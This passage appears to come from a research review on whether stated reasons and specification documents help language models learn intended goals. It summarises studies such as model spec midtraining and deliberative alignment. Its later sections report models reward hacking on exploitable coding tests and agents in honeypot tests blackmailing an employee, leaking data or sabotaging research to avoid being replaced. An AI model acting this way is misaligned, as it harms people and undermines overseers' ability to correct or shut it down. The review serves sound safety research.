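$$r_\parallel(\tau)=\bigl(\phi(\tau)^\top\psi\bigr)\,\frac{\psi^\top\theta}{\lVert\psi\rVert^2}$$

The fraction is constant for each task, so this part of the reward depends on the robot's behaviour only through one score, $\phi(\tau)^\top\psi$. When training begins, that score has no connection to cube size. In a single confounded task, the encoder could encode colour along $\psi$ and achieve the same low loss.

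The second task makes colour a poor basis for the score. Both tasks have the same reason, so they have to share a score. Redness ranks the behaviours correctly in the pick task but incorrectly in the place task, whereas size ranks them correctly in both. A score for "red when picking, blue when placing" would also work, but it is more complicated. The shared reason indicates that the two sets of preferences have a common cause, and the contrast between the tasks shows that the cause is size.

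If this account is right, a made-up word attached to both tasks might have worked nearly as well as "larger", but the researchers didn't test that. They also didn't test ReCouPLe on a single fully confounded task, so the experiment doesn't show that a written reason can identify the intended feature when the data contain no contrast.

But the simple auxiliary loss sometimes helps. In the image version with four tasks, it raised average accuracy with swapped colours from about 0.71 to 0.89, while ReCouPLe reached 0.99.

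### Letting a person reject the learner's explanation

In ReCouPLe, the annotator provides the reason. In *Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment* (2023), the learner instead explains the reward function it has inferred, and a tester who knows the intended reward accepts or rejects the explanation.

The paper's example is a self-driving car that learns from ranked examples of driving. In the data, drivers always stop for a person who is crossing the road with dogs, and no dog ever crosses alone. Several reward functions fit these examples:

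- Stop for people and ignore dogs.
- Stop for people with dogs.
- Stop for people or dogs, which is what the designers intended.
- Stop for anything, including leaves and plastic bags.

Suppose the car has learned to stop for people with dogs. The tester picks a situation from the training data, such as a person with a dog, and asks the learner to explain its reward for that situation. The explanation is a list of numbers showing how much each feature influences the reward. It gives "dog" a low weight, so the tester rejects it. The learner then draws another reward function that fits the data and shows its explanation, and the tester chooses the better of the two. After a round of feedback, the learner updates its probabilities for the possible reward functions, and the process repeats until its explanations pass every test.

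Two reward functions can assign the same reward to a person with a dog and still have different explanations, so the method can distinguish them using only examples in which the person and the dog appear together. The tester doesn't have to think of a case where a dog crosses alone. Armstrong and colleagues' CoinRun method also asks a person to choose, but it needed levels in which the coin and the wall were apart.

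The mathematics is simple when the reward is a weighted sum of features, $R(s)=w^\top\phi(s)$, where φ(s) now lists the features of a situation *s*. The explanation can then be the gradient of the reward, which is the vector of weights *w* itself. A tester who could write down the correct explanation would reveal the entire reward function at once. If the tester only chooses between pairs of random explanations, each choice halves the remaining possibilities on average, so removing *x*% of them takes

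$$k=\log_2\frac{1}{1-x/100}$$

choices. To remove 99% takes about seven. Explanations in practice are not random, and the experiments used 64 choices for weighted sums and 256 for neural networks.

The researchers tested the method in five small simulated environments. The table gives the average reward in new situations with gradient explanations and pairwise choices.

| Environment | Without explanations | With explanations | With the true reward function |
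|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding water | −6.33 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Stopping for people and dogs | −4.19 | −2.01 | −2.00 |
| Avoiding lava, absent from training | −7.72 | −2.50 | −2.50 |
| Planning a safe driving route | −6.20 | −4.41 | −3.58 |
| Collecting coins, avoiding enemies | 0.00 | 29.11 | 29.34 |

The last environment, CoinRush, is similar to CoinRun, but the proxy is colour instead of position. Coins and enemies have fixed colours in training and can have different ones in the test.

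Results depended heavily on the type of explanation. A saliency map shows how strongly a feature affects the reward, but not whether it raises or lowers it. The tester could therefore confirm that dogs mattered while the car could still learn the wrong sign for their effect on the reward. With saliency maps, the average reward in the dog environment was −15.6, far worse than with no explanations.

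These explanations are self-generated, but the tester supplies the information about the goal, which is the outside signal the theory calls for. The method also has two requirements that are hard to meet with a language model. A person must be able to recognize the relevant features, which are named quantities in most of these environments. The explanation must also be faithful, meaning that it identifies what actually causes the reward. A gradient is faithful in this limited sense because a program computes it directly from the reward function. But a language model writes its explanation as a separate output, which may have little to do with how it reached its verdict.

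### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Many recent reward models are language models that write reasons before giving a verdict. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared such reasons with those of human experts.

In one case, a user wanted advertisements for a product called Tips, with a 100-character limit. The expert preferred the second of two answers because the first left out the product's name, used hashtags and exceeded the limit, but noted that the second left out a required idea. OpenAI's o3-mini also chose the second answer, but for its emoji, clear labels and "Under 100 Characters" heading, none of which matched the expert's four points. OpenAI's larger o3 model chose the same answer and matched three of the four points.

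Wang and colleagues measure a model's *rationale consistency*, the average share of expert reasons that the model also gives. Another language model compares the two sets of reasons, and it can match each of the first model's reasons to only one of the expert's, so a vague reason cannot count several times. The best of 19 models scored only about 0.4. The researchers call giving wrong reasons for a right verdict "deceptive alignment", although that term usually refers to a model that behaves well in training so that it can pursue a different goal later. Nothing in the experiment suggests that o3-mini was doing that.

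They then trained reward models in two ways. One kind of training rewarded only the right verdict. The other multiplied two rewards:

$$R=R_{\text{rationale}}\times R_{\text{outcome}}$$

$R_{\text{outcome}}$ is 1 for the right verdict and 0 otherwise. $R_{\text{rationale}}$ is higher when the model lists more of the expert's reasons and puts them near the top. The model gets no reward for a right verdict if none of its reasons match the expert's.

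Training on verdicts alone made the reasons worse. Rationale consistency fell from 0.25 to 0.21, while the combined reward raised it to 0.37. The share of reasons in which the model praised one answer without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62% with verdicts alone, and fell to 0.05% with the combined reward. The two models received almost the same reward for their verdicts during training, so the difference in their reasons could not be detected from that reward.

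The combined reward also improved verdicts on new questions. For the larger of the two trained models, accuracy rose from 75.7% to 82.0% on JudgeBench, a set of difficult comparisons, and from 84.9% to 87.1% on RM-Bench, which tests for subtle errors and for a bias towards style. The RM-Bench result is some evidence that the reasons made the model rely less on superficial features, though the gain is small and the researchers didn't plant a known proxy in the training data. When they used the two reward models to train another language model, the combined version led to a higher score on a creative writing benchmark, 69.1 against 62.0.

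Rewarding only the reasons did not work, because the model gave verdicts that were inconsistent with its own reasoning. Mishra and colleagues observed a similar problem when models worked out the right number and then chose option A. A loss or reward for good explanations improves the explanations, but something else has to connect them to the choice.

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) helps explain why verdicts alone are weak evidence of good judgement. Models that compared two answers often gave the right verdict with a flawed critique, but models that solved mathematics problems rarely reached the right answer through invalid reasoning. Guessing between two answers works half the time, whereas guessing the answer to an open mathematics problem almost always fails. Turning a problem into multiple choice, as Mishra and colleagues did, removes much of the protection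 against lucky guesses.

### Training language models on rationales

Researchers had tried using written reasons with language models before reward models began writing them, with mixed results. In *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?*, Hase and Bansal (2021) reviewed studies that trained models to produce an explanation as well as a label. None had found that this improved performance on the task. Hase and Bansal thought it might be worrying that a model could learn to write coherent explanations without any measurable effect on its task performance.

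In their own experiments, they gave the model explanations as input. Each example was a list of 20 numbers that began with a code. The code 962, for instance, stood for the pairs (80, 40) and (17, 27), and a second number indicated which pair mattered. If the first pair mattered, the label was 1 when the list contained more 80s than 40s. The explanation spelled out both pairs. A model that could look up explanations from earlier examples labelled more than 95% of new lists correctly, while models without explanations stayed below 65%.

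Hase and Bansal also created a confounded version, in which any list with more 80s than 40s also had more 17s than 27s. Explanations led the model to rely on the right pair only in a narrow set of situations. On three existing datasets with human explanations, looking up explanations brought no improvement.

In *Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?*, Chen, He and colleagues (2022) studied a different kind of rationale, made up of words or sentences selected from the input. One part of the model selects the passage, and another predicts the label from that passage alone. They then added distracting text, such as "The tea looks horrible" in a favourable beer review. With the most misleading insertions, these models in many cases lost less than 10% of their performance, compared with 11% to 27% for models that read the whole text.

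But training the models on passages people had marked as the real reasons did not make them more robust. Under attack, their accuracy fell 4 to 10 points more than that of models that had learned to select passages without those marks. As with ReCouPLe, the benefit came mainly from restricting what the prediction could depend on. *Adversarial Attack for Explanation Robustness of Rationalization Models* (2024) likewise found that human-marked passages did not protect such models against attacks that changed which passage they selected.

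Restricting the input can fail when the model chooses the passage. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) shows that training a text selector and a label predictor together can create a false association between the selected text and the label, even if the original data contain none. For instance, the selector could pick a comma from every favourable beer review and a full stop from every unfavourable one. The predictor would then label every review correctly from a "reason" that has nothing to do with the beer.

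Ludan, Meng and colleagues (2023) reported a more encouraging result in *Explanation-based Finetuning Makes Models More Robust to Spurious Cues*. They planted misleading cues in the training data, fine-tuned a language model to write an explanation along with its answer, and tested it on data without the cues. It relied less on the cues than a model fine-tuned on answers alone. The design is close to confounded training, but removing a cue is a milder test than reversing it, because the cue never conflicts with the right feature during the test.

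This result may differ from the earlier failures because a language model trained on a lot of text already connects the words of an explanation with the features they describe. ReCouPLe's trajectory encoder had to learn that connection from the preferences, and Hase and Bansal's codes had no meaning outside the task.

More recent work also finds that reasons can help if they are good. In *Machine Learning from Explanations* (2025), models trained on data with strong misleading features did best on clean test data when they also learned from given reasons. This held for all three datasets and every dataset size in the study. But Xie, Yao and colleagues (2025) warn about the common practice of fine-tuning a small model on reasoning written by a larger one in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations Between Question and Answer via Chain-of-Thought Correctness Perception Distillation*. Some of that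 reasoning does not support its answer or adds nothing to it. A small model trained on such text can learn a false shortcut from question to answer, without using the reasoning in between. They instead train the small model to answer from correct reasoning and to revise wrong reasoning.

### Learning to predict a critique

The closest counterpart to the odd-one-out method in language models is feedback modelling, from *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*. The model answers a question *x* with *y* and receives a reward. A larger model then writes a critique *c* of the answer, and the first model learns to predict that critique:

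$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{feedback}}=\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_h-\log p(c_h\mid x_h,y_h)\Bigr]$$

Here *h* counts the attempts, since the model can revise its answer after reading a critique. Training maximizes

$$J-\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{feedback}}$$

where *J* is the expected reward over all attempts and λ sets the weight of the auxiliary loss. The loss treats the answer as fixed, so it does not directly make any answer more or less likely. As with the odd-one-out agents, it can change behaviour only through shared parameters, which here are almost all of them, because the same network writes both the answers and the critiques.

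The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on critiques from a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The table gives Llama's accuracy on the first attempt, when it had no critique to read.

| Task | Reward only, one attempt in training | Reward only, two attempts in training | With feedback modelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves, a logic puzzle | 0.373 | 0.352 | 0.880 |
| Binary Matrix | 0.125 | 0.950 | 0.978 |
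| Shortest Path | 0.385 | 0.384 | 0.905 |
| MATH500, after training on one set of problems | 0.526 | 0.523 | 0.567 |
| MATH500, after training on another set | 0.558 | 0.578 | 0.636 |

The middle column is the fairer comparison, because feedback modelling also used two attempts. Reading critiques during training improved the first attempt little in most tasks, but having to predict them helped a lot in two of the puzzles and modestly in mathematics. Similarly, Lampinen and colleagues' agents gained nothing from receiving explanations as input but a great deal from predicting them.

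According to the paper's theoretical analysis, the benefit arises because rewards are scarce. A model that succeeds in a fraction ε of its attempts needs on the order of 1/ε attempts to reliably estimate how to change even one aspect of its behaviour. Before training, Llama solved about one Binary Matrix puzzle in 1,000. A critique gives the model something to learn from after every failure, and it can change parts of the network's internal representation that rare rewards barely affect. The analysis assumes a simplified model and a fixed set of attempts, but it is consistent with the idea that an auxiliary loss works by making useful features available.

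None of this tests how a model chooses between goals. The main experiments cover puzzles, mathematics and writing, and none includes a proxy that earned full reward in training but failed in the test. The researchers mention that a model trained with reinforcement learning can get stuck calling every problem infeasible, and that critiques help it escape. But that habit already earns a low reward, so the reward and the critique both discourage it, whereas in confounded training only the critique could discourage reliance on the proxy.

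A critic that checks the reasoning might flag a correct answer that the model reached by always choosing A, but a critic that checks only the answer would not.

### A direct test in language models

A direct test would reward a language model on tasks where the intended goal and a proxy both lead to reward, train it to state why it earned each reward, and then test it on tasks where the two conflict. As of December 2026, no published study appears to do all three. One could easily exist under another name, because researchers also describe the problem as shortcut learning, spurious cues, causal confusion or position bias.

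The experiment by Mishra and colleagues comes closest to testing this. The right answer to every training problem was option A, so models could earn the reward for correctness either by solving the problem or by always choosing A. The test separated these two strategies, but the researchers never asked the models why they had earned a reward. They rewarded each answer for its format and for the correct letter, not for the quality of its reasoning.

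One of their examples suggests that a correct explanation might not be enough. A trained Qwen2.5 3B was asked how much more one juice box cost than another. It worked out the prices as $11 and $9 and the difference as $2, which was option D, but then answered A. A model like this could plausibly explain, correctly, that it had been rewarded for finding the right price, and still choose A.

The missing experiment would need only a few additions to theirs. All copies of a model would train on the same problems with the same rewards, and they would differ in what happens after each answer:

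- One copy would receive only the reward.
- Another would learn to predict a supplied reason, such as "you earned the reward because the difference is $2".
- Another would write its own reason and train on that.
- Another would learn to predict unrelated text of the same length.

The researchers would then shuffle the options and count how often each copy still chose A. The copy with unrelated text would show whether any extra prediction task has the same effect.

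The supplied reason should mention the number from each problem. The model could learn a fixed sentence such as "you solved the problem correctly" without looking at the mathematics, which is the same weakness as in CoinRun. The reason should also come after the answer, because a model that writes the reason first could use it to work out the answer. The experiment would then test whether extra reasoning helps, instead of testing the effect of learning why an answer earned reward.

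The larger Qwen2.5 models mostly did not rely on the proxy even without written reasons, so reasons could hardly improve their results. A more susceptible model, such as Llama 3.1 8B, would be a better choice for testing whether reasons help.

Testing only on mathematics could also be misleading. Mishra and colleagues trained their biased models for another 200 steps with shuffled options, which gave them many counterexamples. Some models recovered on mathematics, but in two runs Qwen2.5 1.5B still chose A on about 84% of general-knowledge questions. On the moral question where option A was harmful, it still chose A in 70% of samples, down from 84% before the extra training. If reasons work by changing the goal, their effect should extend to questions like these that were not used in training.

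## Can identical training data teach different values when the stated reasons differ?

ReCouPLe and feedback modelling attach a reason to each preference or answer. A language model can also be trained on the reasons before it sees any examples of the behaviour. AI companies already write suitable material, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, which describe how the companies want their models to behave. The standard approach is then to fine-tune the model on demonstrations of that behaviour. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) suspect that this can fail because demonstrations don't specify the principle behind them. Their method adds a stage called midtraining between pretraining and fine-tuning, in which the model is trained on synthetic documents that discuss the specification, including what the model should value and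 why. The model is then fine-tuned on conversations in which an assistant behaves as the specification describes.

The documents give the model reasons, because whoever writes the specification knows the intended values. During midtraining, the model learns to predict the text of these reasons but never has to explain its own answers.

### The cheese experiment

In the simplest experiment, the demonstrations are conversations in which the assistant prefers some cheeses to others, such as cream cheese to Brie. These preferences could come from a liking for affordable things, a liking for American culture, or just a taste for those cheeses. Li and colleagues wrote one specification that gave affordability as the reason and another that gave American culture. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on documents about the first specification and another copy on documents about the second, then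 fine-tuned both on the same cheese conversations.

The copy with the affordability documents preferred cheaper items in art, transport and fashion. The copy with the American documents endorsed more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. These results are averages over four training runs. As a control, the researchers gave other copies the documents and ordinary instruction training, but no cheese conversations. These copies showed the values less strongly, so the cheese examples also contributed.

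This is close to training a model on examples that fit more than one set of values, then testing it on cases where those values lead to different behaviour. Both copies of the model had the same demonstrations, so the difference between them must come from the documents.

This setup differs from goal misgeneralization in CoinRun in two ways. The training used demonstrations instead of rewards, and the tests mostly measured stated preferences. A model can say it prefers affordable art without having to give up anything for it.

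### Did the reasons change what the examples taught?

The American documents might have made the model more pro-American by themselves, with the cheese examples adding a small separate effect. A developer who only wants to instil the value may not mind, but it would mean the documents had not helped the model interpret its examples, which is the purpose of giving a reason in confounded training.

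Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, repeated the experiment on six models and measured this directly. Let *T* be how strongly a model shows the value after a given combination of training. They calculated

$$I=T_{\text{both}}-T_{\text{cheese}}-T_{\text{documents}}+T_{\text{neither}}$$

Suppose a model takes the pro-American option 50% of the time with neither kind of training, 55% after the cheese examples alone and 60% after the documents alone. If the two effects added up, the combination would give 65%. If it gives 75% instead, then *I* is 0.10, which is the extra effect of combining the reason with the examples.

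The table gives *I* for each model and value. An asterisk marks estimates whose 95% confidence interval excludes zero.

| Model | Affordability | American culture |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | −0.040 | +0.160* |
| Gemma | +0.115* | +0.043* |
| OLMo | −0.008 | +0.092* |
| Qwen | −0.025 | +0.020 |
| Mistral Nemo | +0.199* | +0.010 |
| Granite | +0.084* | +0.062* |

The stated reasons sometimes changed what the examples taught, but not consistently. Llama, the model family Li and colleagues used, showed a clear effect for American culture and none for affordability. The reproduction was approximate because some of the original data and scoring code was unavailable, and it used only one training run per condition.

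### A stricter test with rival goals

Baines and colleagues also designed a test in which the model makes choices instead of stating preferences. In an invented world, an AI dispatcher assigns crews to trading voyages. It could maximize profit by choosing the cheapest crew, or it could follow a charter that has no rules about cost. Among other rules, the charter requires a crew to have enough skill for the voyage and gives priority to crews with fewer voyages that year.

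One copy of GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, was trained on documents about dispatchers who follow the charter, a second on documents about dispatchers who maximize profit, and a control copy on unrelated text. The first two were trained on 190 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of these documents. All three were then trained on 8,192 demonstrations in which the charter and the prices pointed to the same crew, and tested on cases in which the two pointed to different crews.

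The researchers also repeated the fine-tuning after replacing 164 of the demonstrations (2%) with cases where the two goals conflicted. The table shows how often each copy chose the charter's crew in the test.

| Documents | Confounded demonstrations only | 2% favour the charter | 2% favour profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| About the charter | 90% | 92% | 13% |
| Unrelated text | 37% | 77% | 5% |
| About profit | 5% | 38% | 0% |

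The first column is strong evidence that text given to a model in advance can determine which goal it learns when the demonstrations fit more than one. But the effect depends on the model's size. The documents made no difference to a model with 4 billion parameters, but they raised the share of charter choices from 22% to 65% for one with 12 billion.

Baines and colleagues see the last column as a sign that midtraining is brittle, since 164 examples outweighed 190 million tokens of documents. How much this matters depends on whether the 164 examples are correct. In goal misgeneralization the training signal is correct by definition, so any example that distinguishes the intended goal from another favours the intended one and reinforces what the documents teach. If the examples are wrong, the documents give little protection against them.

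Without any documents about the charter, just 164 correct counterexamples raised charter choices from 37% to 77%. This was a much smaller share of the training data than the maze agents needed. A developer who can write a few hundred reliable conflict cases may therefore get most of the benefit without generating a large collection of documents.

About half of the documents worked through particular cases, and the researchers think these probably included counterexamples in which the charter and profit led to different choices. When they replaced the worked cases with general descriptions, the 12-billion-parameter model chose the charter's crew 37% of the time, compared with 65% before and 22% for the control. The 15-point gain over the control is a cleaner estimate of the effect of describing the goal alone.

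Descriptions also generalized weakly to rules that the demonstrations never showed. In another experiment, every demonstration followed the charter, but two of its seven clauses never affected the choice. The charter documents raised GLM's compliance with those two clauses from 19% to 53%, and a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model's from 26% to 37%. In a second fictional setting, a programming language called Python 4, fine-tuning on some of the rules made the models use the others less. After 1,024 training examples, the largest model's use of the undemonstrated rules fell from 75% to 50%.

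### From demonstrations to rewards

Baines and colleagues also replaced the demonstrations with reinforcement learning on the confounded assignments, using a Gemma 4 model with 26 billion parameters. When the model answered without written reasoning, the charter documents raised charter choices by only about 8 percentage points over the control, and both versions mostly chose the cheapest crew. With written reasoning, the documents had a moderate effect before reinforcement learning, and that effect shrank slightly during training. This experiment is closer than the cheese experiment to the proposal to explain rewards, and its result is much less encouraging.

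Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, found a case in which documents changed what a model learned from rewards. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 19,000 documents that described reward hackers as people who judge actions by their consequences. They then used reinforcement learning on coding problems with exploitable tests, which taught the model to hack. Afterwards it gave consequence-based answers to ethical questions much more often. Neither the documents nor the reinforcement learning had a comparable effect alone.

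Learning to hack tends to make models behave badly in other ways too. A second set of about 56,000 documents, which presented hacking as a helpful way for developers to find flaws, failed to break the model's existing link between the two. The model came to describe hacking favourably, but after reinforcement learning it scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on a scale of misconduct, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that learned to hack without training on the documents.

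Jose and Stastny suggest that documents can add a new association more easily than they can override an old one, though they caution that this distinction simplifies several factors. If they are right, reasons will help most when a model has no strong preference between the two goals. The CoinRun agent, by contrast, already favours the proxy.

### Agents that face replacement

Li and colleagues also tested whether midtraining improves behaviour with more serious consequences. In their agent tests, the model handles a company's email and discovers that it may be replaced. It can try to prevent this by harmful means, such as leaking company data or endangering an employee. The demonstrations contained only simple, single question-and-answer exchanges, so the tests were well out of distribution.

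The specification explained how fear of being shut down can distort judgement and why a model with limited knowledge should distrust the argument that the end justifies the means. It also drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The comparison method, based on deliberative alignment, used demonstrations with written reasoning about the specification but no documents. The table shows the average rate of misconduct. The figures in parentheses are from Baines and colleagues, who reran the tests on the released models.

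| Model | Before this training | Demonstrations with reasoning | Documents, then demonstrations with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% (67%) | 48% (48%) | 5% (3%) |
| Qwen3-32B | 54% (51%) | 14% (14%) | 7% (11%) |

The documents had a large effect on Qwen2.5 and a small one on Qwen3, where demonstrations had already removed most of the misconduct. Even when the demonstrations contained no written reasoning, the models trained on the documents outperformed the comparison method.

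Midtraining also reduced the number of demonstrations needed. Li and colleagues varied this number from 1,250 to 80,000 while keeping the documents at 41 million tokens. To reach comparable performance, Qwen2.5 needed about 40 times fewer demonstrations with the documents than without them. Qwen3 needed about 60 times fewer when the demonstrations had no written reasoning and 10 times fewer when they did. These ratios don't account for the documents themselves, and each comes from one training run. With the largest sets of demonstrations with reasoning, Qwen3 did about equally well with and without the documents. Both versions showed almost no misconduct, so only a harder test could show whether the documents still helped.

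These tests show that the models behaved better in an unfamiliar situation, but unlike the cheese experiment, they don't compare two explanations of the same demonstrations. They also used a different order of training. In the forum discussion of *Model Spec Midtraining*, one of the researchers explains that the agent experiments started with models that had already gone through instruction training, to find out whether the method could improve finished models. A commenter worries that a model that already has a sense of what it is may treat the documents as describing a role to play.

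A lower rate of misconduct could also partly reflect lost ability. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) points out that Li and colleagues report no capability tests for these models, which were trained on demonstrations containing reasoning written by Claude. Training on another model's reasoning can damage a model's abilities. In Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*, a follow-up on Gemini 3 Flash, researchers had to distinguish models that refused a harmful action from models that had forgotten how to use their tools. There is no direct evidence that the Qwen models lost abilities in this way.

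Baines and colleagues also replaced some of Qwen2.5's demonstrations with answers that violated the specification. With 2% of the demonstrations replaced, misconduct rose from 6% to 31% in the model that had been trained on the documents, compared with 65% in the one that hadn't. With 20% replaced, the model trained on the documents reached 67%, the same as before any of this training. Li and colleagues had reported that midtrained models withstood such examples much better. But the curve behind that claim starts at about 50% misconduct, which left little room for a rise, and they report 5% elsewhere for the same training.

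### Rules, reasons and more rules

The improvement might come from knowing the reasons, or from reading more about the rules. To separate these possibilities, Li and colleagues wrote three specifications based on the same five rules. The first contained only the rules and the behaviour they required. The second added explanations of the values behind each rule. The third divided the rules into many subrules and was as long as the second. They used the same amount of training text for each.

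Adding reasons and adding subrules both reduced misconduct in the agent tests. Because subrules helped by covering more situations in detail, the lower rate with reasons is weak evidence that the reasons themselves made the difference.

The models' written reasoning is better evidence. Li and colleagues counted cases of policy misuse, in which a model reinterprets its own safety rules to justify a harmful action.

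| Model | Rules only | Rules with subrules | Rules with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 20% | 12% | 2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 6% | 2% | 0% |

For Qwen2.5, reasons reduced policy misuse much more than subrules did in a specification of equal length. A plausible explanation is that a model can read a rule's wording too narrowly to cover a case where the rule's purpose still applies. Qwen3 showed a difference in the same direction, but it was too small to add much evidence.

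A later experiment found almost no benefit from reasons. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b on three constitutions with the same five rules, which included avoiding harm, being honest and preferring the American cheeses from Li and colleagues' experiment. The first constitution gave no reasons. The second gave the reason that the rules were assigned to the model by its constitution. The third derived the other rules from a commitment to American interests. Its reason for avoiding harm, for example, was that America's lead in AI depends on the world's trust.

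The models learned these reasons. When asked to explain a choice, the second model cited its constitution and the third cited benefits to America. But the three differed little on tests of misconduct and honesty. They still differed little after reinforcement learning that rewarded them for breaking the rules, and they argued their way around the rule against harm about equally often.

This weakens the case for reasons in general but doesn't overturn the earlier result. American interests are an odd reason to be honest or avoid harm, whereas Li and colleagues explained the motivation behind each rule. Khursheed and colleagues also trained the models on documents, demonstrations and rewards for following the constitution, which may have left less for reasons to add. They ran this training only once per constitution, so they could easily have missed a modest difference.

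### Whether the effect survives later training

Commercial models go through much more training after the documents than most of these models did. In March 2026, the OpenAI paper *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* described a test on a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini. One version was trained on 230,000 documents about AI systems that behaved well, another on the same number about systems that behaved badly, and a third on neither set. All three then went through reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning tasks. They still differed on questions similar to the documents, but their average scores on agent tests did not differ significantly. The documents described fictional situations and did not explain a specification, so the result may not apply fully to Li and colleagues' method.

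*Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) examines a 120-billion-parameter model midtrained on documents about a constitution. After fine-tuning, the model blackmailed in 31.5% of trials of an agent test, compared with 37% for a control model. After reinforcement learning, the rates were 32.5% and 45%. The researchers then calculated how midtraining had changed the model's parameters and applied those changes to the finished control model. Its blackmail rate fell to 1.2% for the fine-tuned version and 0.2% for the version with reinforcement learning. Later training had therefore undone much of the benefit that the documents could provide.

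When Google DeepMind midtrained Gemini 3 Flash on documents about desirable traits, results improved on most of its safety tests, while fine-tuning on demonstrations improved all of them. The first midtrained models could list the traits but didn't reliably show them in conversation, and the team spent many weeks without positive results. The team eventually found it useful to plan which trait each document would show, how the trait would appear and why the behaviour was an example of it. It did not separately test how much the "why" contributed.

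### Predicting what a value will teach

Even a well-chosen reason can have side effects, because training on one value changes how a model treats others. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, measured these effects for values from Anthropic's constitution. They trained separate copies of four models on each of 49 values, then tested every copy on 66 values in situations where two values conflicted. If training raised a model's score on another value from *a* to *a′*, they recorded the share of the remaining gap that it closed:

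$$G=\frac{a'-a}{1-a}$$

If the score rose from 0.6 to 0.8, for example, *G* was 0.5. For a fall in the score, they divided by *a* instead.

The researchers then tried to predict these numbers before training. Similarity between the written descriptions of two values barely predicted the actual effects, with a rank correlation of 0.05. Similarity between the model's internal activity when it applied the two values did better, at 0.45, but this was still well below the best possible score for this kind of prediction, about 0.89.

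The internal measure also helped predict how firmly a model would hold to a set of values. Liu and colleagues trained 64 copies of a model on different sets of six values, then inserted into the conversation a response that violated those values. Models whose values had similar internal representations were more likely to return to them (correlation 0.43). Similarity between the written descriptions again predicted little (0.12).

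A developer choosing between "affordability" and "American culture" as the reason for a preference may therefore struggle to predict from the wording what else the model will learn. Liu and colleagues trained on examples of each value, without documents that explained it, so the effect of a written reason may be easier or harder to predict than the effect of those examples.

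## Does training on reasons as well as actions improve conduct in unfamiliar situations?

Developers can also write demonstrations in which the assistant explains its choices. OpenAI did this in 2024 with a method called deliberative alignment, and Anthropic later did something similar to stop its models from blackmailing people in simulated tests. Both companies found that the trained models behaved better in situations unlike their training examples, but the reasons weren't the only change, so they may not account for all of the improvement.

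### Reasoning from written policies

In ordinary safety training, the developer's policy determines which answers earn a high score, but the model never reads the policy. It has to work out the rules from scored examples, much as the CoinRun agent has to work out its goal from rewards. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024), by Melody Guan and colleagues, describes how to teach a reasoning model the text itself:

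1. Developers train the model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. They add the relevant part of the policy to the instructions for each safety-related prompt. The model writes a chain of thought that refers to the policy, then an answer.
3. A reward model with access to the policy filters out poor examples.
4. The developers delete the policy from the instructions and fine-tune the model on what is left. To reproduce the chain of thought, the model has to learn what the policy contains.
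5. They apply reinforcement learning, with the same reward model scoring the answers.

OpenAI trained o1 this way. In one example, a user sent it a coded request for a payment method that the police couldn't trace. The model decoded the request, recalled the policy against helping people break the law, and refused. Compared with GPT-4o, o1 was better at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety training, and it also refused fewer harmless requests. OpenAI also reports that o1 generalized strongly to safety scenarios outside its training distribution. But o1 reasons before it answers and GPT-4o doesn't, so comparing the two can't isolate the effect of learning the policy.

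Later results are mixed. *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines* reports that models trained to reason from written guidelines coped much better with unfamiliar attacks than models trained only to refuse. *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* (2026) finds that when models consulted detailed safety rules while answering, they consistently became less helpful and only sometimes safer. Training them to reason from past cases made them safer and reduced unnecessary refusals. That fits the dispatcher experiment by Baines and colleagues, in which most of the documents' effect disappeared without the worked cases. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) attributes some of the unsafe behaviour that remains after this training to the base model, which the training started from.

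The blogger thezvi, in *On Deliberative Alignment*, accepts that the method works well against jailbreaks but would be alarmed to see it become the main alignment strategy. He thinks it helps a model that already has good aims make fewer mistakes within a written framework, but would only make a model with bad aims better at pursuing them. *Deliberative Alignment, And The Spec* points out that o1 scored only about 95% on one benchmark, so the method had not fully solved even the easier problem of refusing harmful requests in a chat.

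### Tests that offer an unethical shortcut

Refusing a request is a narrow kind of good conduct. Li and colleagues used tests like those introduced in Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, in which an agent comes across an unethical way to achieve its assigned goal or avoid being shut down. In one scenario, the agent's goal is to serve American interests. It learns from company emails that an employee named Kyle is about to wipe it and is having an affair. It can threaten to expose the affair unless he cancels the wipe.

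Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in up to 96% of trials, according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, which describes the company's attempt to fix the problem. Two related tests give the agent a chance to sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Researchers call such tests honeypots because they contain bait.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) consider three possible causes of such behaviour: safety training accidentally rewarded it, other training generalized badly, or safety training left gaps. They mainly blame the gaps. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of conversations in which the model had no tools. They suggest that in an unfamiliar agent scenario, the model treats the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and falls back on what it learned from pretraining text, including science fiction about AI. Consistent with this, Claude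 Sonnet 4 sabotaged cancer research more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

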